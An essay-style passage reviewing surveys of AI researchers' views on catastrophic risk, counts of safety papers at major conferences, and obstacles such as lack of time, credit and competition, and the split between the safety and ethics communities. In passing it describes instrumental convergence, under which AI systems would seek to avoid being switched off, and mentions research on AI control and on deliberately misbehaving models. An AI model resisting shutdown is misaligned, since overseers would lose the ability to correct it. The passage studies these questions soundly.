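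*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 people how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and whether they agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% thought that people generally overstate these risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% (77 + 43 − 100) agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

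Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains some of the disagreement. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off, and 63% of respondents had at most heard the term. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 37% knew at least a little about it.) However, 43% knew equally little about empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, so not recognising a term may be weak evidence that someone doesn't know the ideas behind it. The least concerned respondents also tended to know the least about safety, but this may be because people who are already worried read more about it.

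The largest of the three surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of concerns. The team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Two thirds of respondents thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects on the world. When asked what worried them most, 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and only 3% existential risk, meaning the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction.

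O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to public debate about AI. It shows that few researchers put extinction first, but not how many worry about it at all, since someone whose main concern is misinformation may worry about extinction too. A result more relevant to safety practices is that almost a quarter of the answers were about what users do with AI. A researcher who believes the danger comes from users may see preventing it as mostly someone else's job.

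| Survey | When | Responses analysed | Who is missing or underrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September to October 2019 | 524 (17% of those contacted) | Company researchers and people with many citations |
| Field | Published in 2025 | 111 (10%) | Company researchers, who made up 16% of the sample |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 (4%) | People who do not publish in English, and company researchers |

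In all three surveys, most of the people contacted never replied, and those who did may care more about the subject than those who didn't. The 68% in the first survey is about 356 people, or 12% of those Zhang and colleagues contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this includes everyone who started the survey. Field recruited some people through an AI safety fellowship, which probably raised the level of concern.

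### How many papers are about safety

A July 2026 count of safety research at the leading conferences covered all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

| Year | Share about safety | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
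|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Mistakes by the language model probably don't explain much of this growth. It labelled only nine papers from 2019 as safety research, so it can't have mislabelled many ordinary papers from that year. It may make more mistakes with recent papers if abstracts now mention safety more often.

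Deciding what counts as AI safety is a bigger problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a simple definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how people in the field think and talk. Research on fairness would qualify under that definition, but the count puts it in a separate class. The definition that Zhang and colleagues gave their respondents would also include much of the work on truthfulness and reliability. So the 68% who wanted more safety work in 2019 were not necessarily asking for the kind of paper that now makes up 8.3% of the total.

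Interpretability, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its output, is the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training, which teaches models to behave as people intend, is second with 457, followed by resistance to inputs designed to fool a model (298) and red-teaming (286). Some of this research also improves products. Even a company that doesn't worry about safety wants its chatbot to follow instructions, and this commercial interest may explain part of the growth.

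Most of the growth has come from outside specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available full text (16%) did. The true figure is probably higher, because the search used a fixed list of organisations and checked only authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. But even if it were twice as high, about two thirds of the papers would have no such tie.

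Researchers who want more safety research but do none themselves are not necessarily inconsistent. If 1% of papers are about safety and everyone would like 2%, only one researcher in a hundred has to change topic. Practices such as documentation are different, because a specialist cannot easily write the datasheet for a colleague's data. If most researchers approve of documentation but don't do it, something must be stopping them.

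### Lack of time and credit

Attitudes to reproducibility show the gap between what researchers approve of and what their field does. In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 149 researchers in 2022 and 149 in 2024, most of them in natural language processing (NLP). In 2024, 97% thought that work in their field should be easy to recreate, but only 9% were happy with how the field handled reproducibility.

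Some respondents seem to overrate their own practices. About 46% said that when they report automatic scores for a system, they always or frequently have people evaluate it too. Thomson and colleagues compare this kind of claim with a review of papers from ACL, a leading NLP conference, in which only 21 of 115 papers with an evaluation (18%) used human evaluators. Similarly, 57% thought other researchers could easily recreate their work without contacting them. But of the 120 who had tried to recreate someone else's work, only 42% always or frequently got broadly the same results.

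Thomson and colleagues also asked why people did not repeat human evaluations, whether their own or someone else's. Of the 72 who had run one but never tried to repeat one, 37 cited a lack of time, 29 a lack of funding and 23 the difficulty of publishing the result. But 36 said the need had not arisen in their research. Researchers can easily agree that work in general should be repeatable and never come across a particular experiment that seems worth repeating.

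Better tools do not seem to have helped much. Between the two surveys, the share of people who cited a lack of tools as a reason for not running or repeating human evaluations fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share who had run one rose by only three points. When Thomson and colleagues combined the answers to related questions, they found statistically significant increases in awareness of reproducibility and in attempts to reproduce work, but the increase in steps to make one's own work reproducible was not significant. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond, but that should affect the comparison between years less than the figures for any one year.

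Staff who promote ethics in companies report similar obstacles. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of ethics teams. Interviewees described their colleagues as largely "agreeable". One met little open opposition but heard replies like "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product managers controlled the time and money for a fairness test or a new dataset, and a test that delayed the launch was not in their interest. Product teams also often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive.

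It was also hard to get credit for this work, because companies reward what they can measure. An intern had to show that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but never saw evidence strong enough to do so. Engineers who were offered a tool for measuring fairness asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, a question that often had no clear answer.

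People who say they have no time may be overworked, or they may prefer to spend the time on something else. Tools that take less time to use should help people who are overworked, but people with other priorities may put any time saved into the next product. The staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed tried to address both problems. Some made their tools as easy to use as possible, and others avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. The interviews can't show which approach works better. Only four of the 25 people interviewed worked outside ethics, so the product teams' views are mostly missing.

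### What the field rewards

Researchers want their papers accepted, so the qualities they emphasise are a clue to what they think reviewers value. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through the main sections sentence by sentence and noted every quality the papers presented as desirable.

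| What the papers contained | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance presented as a merit | 96% |
| Ability to generalise presented as a merit | 89% |
| Efficiency presented as a merit | 84% |
| Novelty presented as a merit | 77% |
| Any mention of a need in society | 32% |
| Any mention of possible harm | 2% |

Deciding which values a sentence expresses takes judgement, and pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained. They agreed more closely on whether a paper mentioned harm. Only one of the 100 papers discussed possible harm, and one more mentioned it.

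This shows that a paper could become famous without mentioning harm, but not that reviewers would have punished authors for mentioning it. Testing that would require comparing papers that discussed harm with similar ones that did not. All 100 papers also date from before 2020, when NeurIPS first required impact statements and most authors wrote one. Before then, authors probably didn't discuss harm more because it wasn't customary than because they couldn't think of anything to say.

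*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Performance, generalisability and novelty still stood out in computer vision, one of the largest areas of AI. Across the AI subfields, authors expressed seven of the ten values more often over time, but they may simply have become better at advertising their work. Jiang and colleagues used word lists, which Birhane and colleagues had tried and rejected because such lists favour values that are easy to spot.

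An emphasis on performance can discourage safety testing, because a good test may find nothing wrong. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that relying too heavily on predictive performance to judge new methods gives researchers unhealthy incentives, and that the field should welcome negative results. A researcher who spends three months looking for a dangerous flaw without finding one has learned something useful, but may have trouble publishing it.

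### The risk to individuals

Someone who raises a safety problem at work may also suffer for it personally. In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, promotion depended on launches and on targets such as revenue or the number of users. One interviewee said that arguing loudly for slowing down was "a risky thing to do." Another, whom they call Dave, had started his company's work on AI ethics and later left. He expected that he would have to become the whistle-blower if a problem came to light around a launch, and he saw nothing that would protect him if he did.

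Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also often the most committed to the work. They pointed to Timnit Gebru, the datasheet proposal's lead author, whose departure from Google was widely reported.

Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, and the sample could be biased in either direction. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but many of those invited declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Some interviewees also had good experiences with curious and helpful colleagues.

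Researchers sound braver in surveys. In the 2019 survey, 31% told Zhang and colleagues they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Saying this about a hypothetical case carries no risk. Autonomous weapons are also an unusually clear issue, and many colleagues would probably object too. An employee who asks for another week of testing on an ordinary product may be the only one asking, and will need help from the same engineers again next month.

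Reorganisations make this harder by breaking up the working relationships that ethics staff depend on when they have no authority of their own. The intern who had to find evidence of harm had three managers in three months.

### Competition between groups

Researchers who agree that a practice is valuable may still be reluctant to adopt it first. Suppose two laboratories each write ten papers a year, and one starts spending a fifth of its time getting outsiders to check its results. It now writes eight, so it falls behind if funders and employers count papers. If both laboratories did this, both would write eight and neither would fall behind, but each would still prefer the other to start.

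Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that stricter standards of evidence face this problem. Navaie also ran a pilot study of ten papers on alignment and related safety topics. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its main claim.

Ten papers is a small sample, and Navaie judged them alone. The 95% confidence interval for the share with independent checks runs from 0% to 28%. But the researchers who wrote these papers presumably care about safety already, so a lack of approval is unlikely to be what stopped them. They took the steps that one person can finish in an afternoon but left out independent checks, which need a second team.

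If competition is the main obstacle, researchers should be more willing to support a rule that binds everyone than to act alone. Some survey results fit this. Most respondents in 2019 supported pre-publication review as a norm for research institutions. In Thomson and colleagues' 2024 survey, 64% said they would submit reproduction studies, or more of them, if conferences reserved some places for them. But people may also support a rule because they don't expect it to affect them. Separating these explanations would require asking the same people whether they would adopt a practice alone and whether they would if their rivals had to as well.

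### Safety and ethics as separate camps

Researchers who worry about harm from AI don't all work together. Those who call their subject AI safety mostly study how to control very capable models, while those who call it AI ethics mostly study harm that AI already does, such as discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords from either field, then had a language model remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers.

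One study of collaboration among AI safety and ethics researchers labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If authors in two groups of about these sizes had paired up at random, roughly half of collaborations would have stayed within one group. More than 85% of the connections between the two groups came from 5% of the papers.

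The separation is real, but the 83.1% probably overstates it. The labels come from the same papers that create the collaborations, so writing a safety paper together moves both people towards the safety label. In addition, 51% of authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, though a single paper was enough to count.

Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments behind the split. People in ethics often say that speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is harming now. People on the technical side reply that demands for justice or inclusion can be too vague for an engineer to act on. Each argument is partly a complaint about priorities, and someone could accept both.

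The split between researchers concerned with fairness and those worried about catastrophe may slow the spread of safety practices. The first group did much to develop model cards and datasheets, while tests for dangerous capabilities come mainly from the second. A researcher who thinks the other camp is a distraction may not look closely at what it recommends. This is a guess, because Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two camps write papers together, not whether they use each other's practices.

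### When a close community helps

A 2024 ethnography cited by O'Donovan and colleagues describes how the safety side became a community. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and out of worries about human extinction and the far future. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions connect its members. A student might join a campus group, read the books it recommends, take a job at an AI company and keep up with new research through the forums. The researchers argue that outsiders need to understand this culture to judge the community's claims, which increasingly influence policy.

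Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's burdens by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. A group whose members mostly read one another's work can miss objections that an outsider would raise at once.

But a close community can also help people adopt a demanding practice. The student in the ethnography keeps meeting people who take the same unusual idea seriously, and complex contagion depends on this kind of repeated exposure. Someone alone in a large department may approve of the idea but never act on it.

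The count of conference papers is consistent with this. More than half of the few safety papers in 2019 had ties to safety organisations, but by 2026 most did not, as one would expect if interest in the topic began in a small community and then spread. Other causes could also have produced this pattern. The share of safety papers rose fastest after the release of ChatGPT, when far more researchers had a reason to study how chatbots misbehave.

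Some of the community's topics have hardly spread. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers were about control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. Only five were about models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The count leaves out blog posts, workshop papers and preprints, where much of this work appears. Still, machine learning researchers can work on the topics that did best at conferences, such as interpretability and resistance to misleading inputs, using familiar methods and without first accepting that a model might act against its developers.
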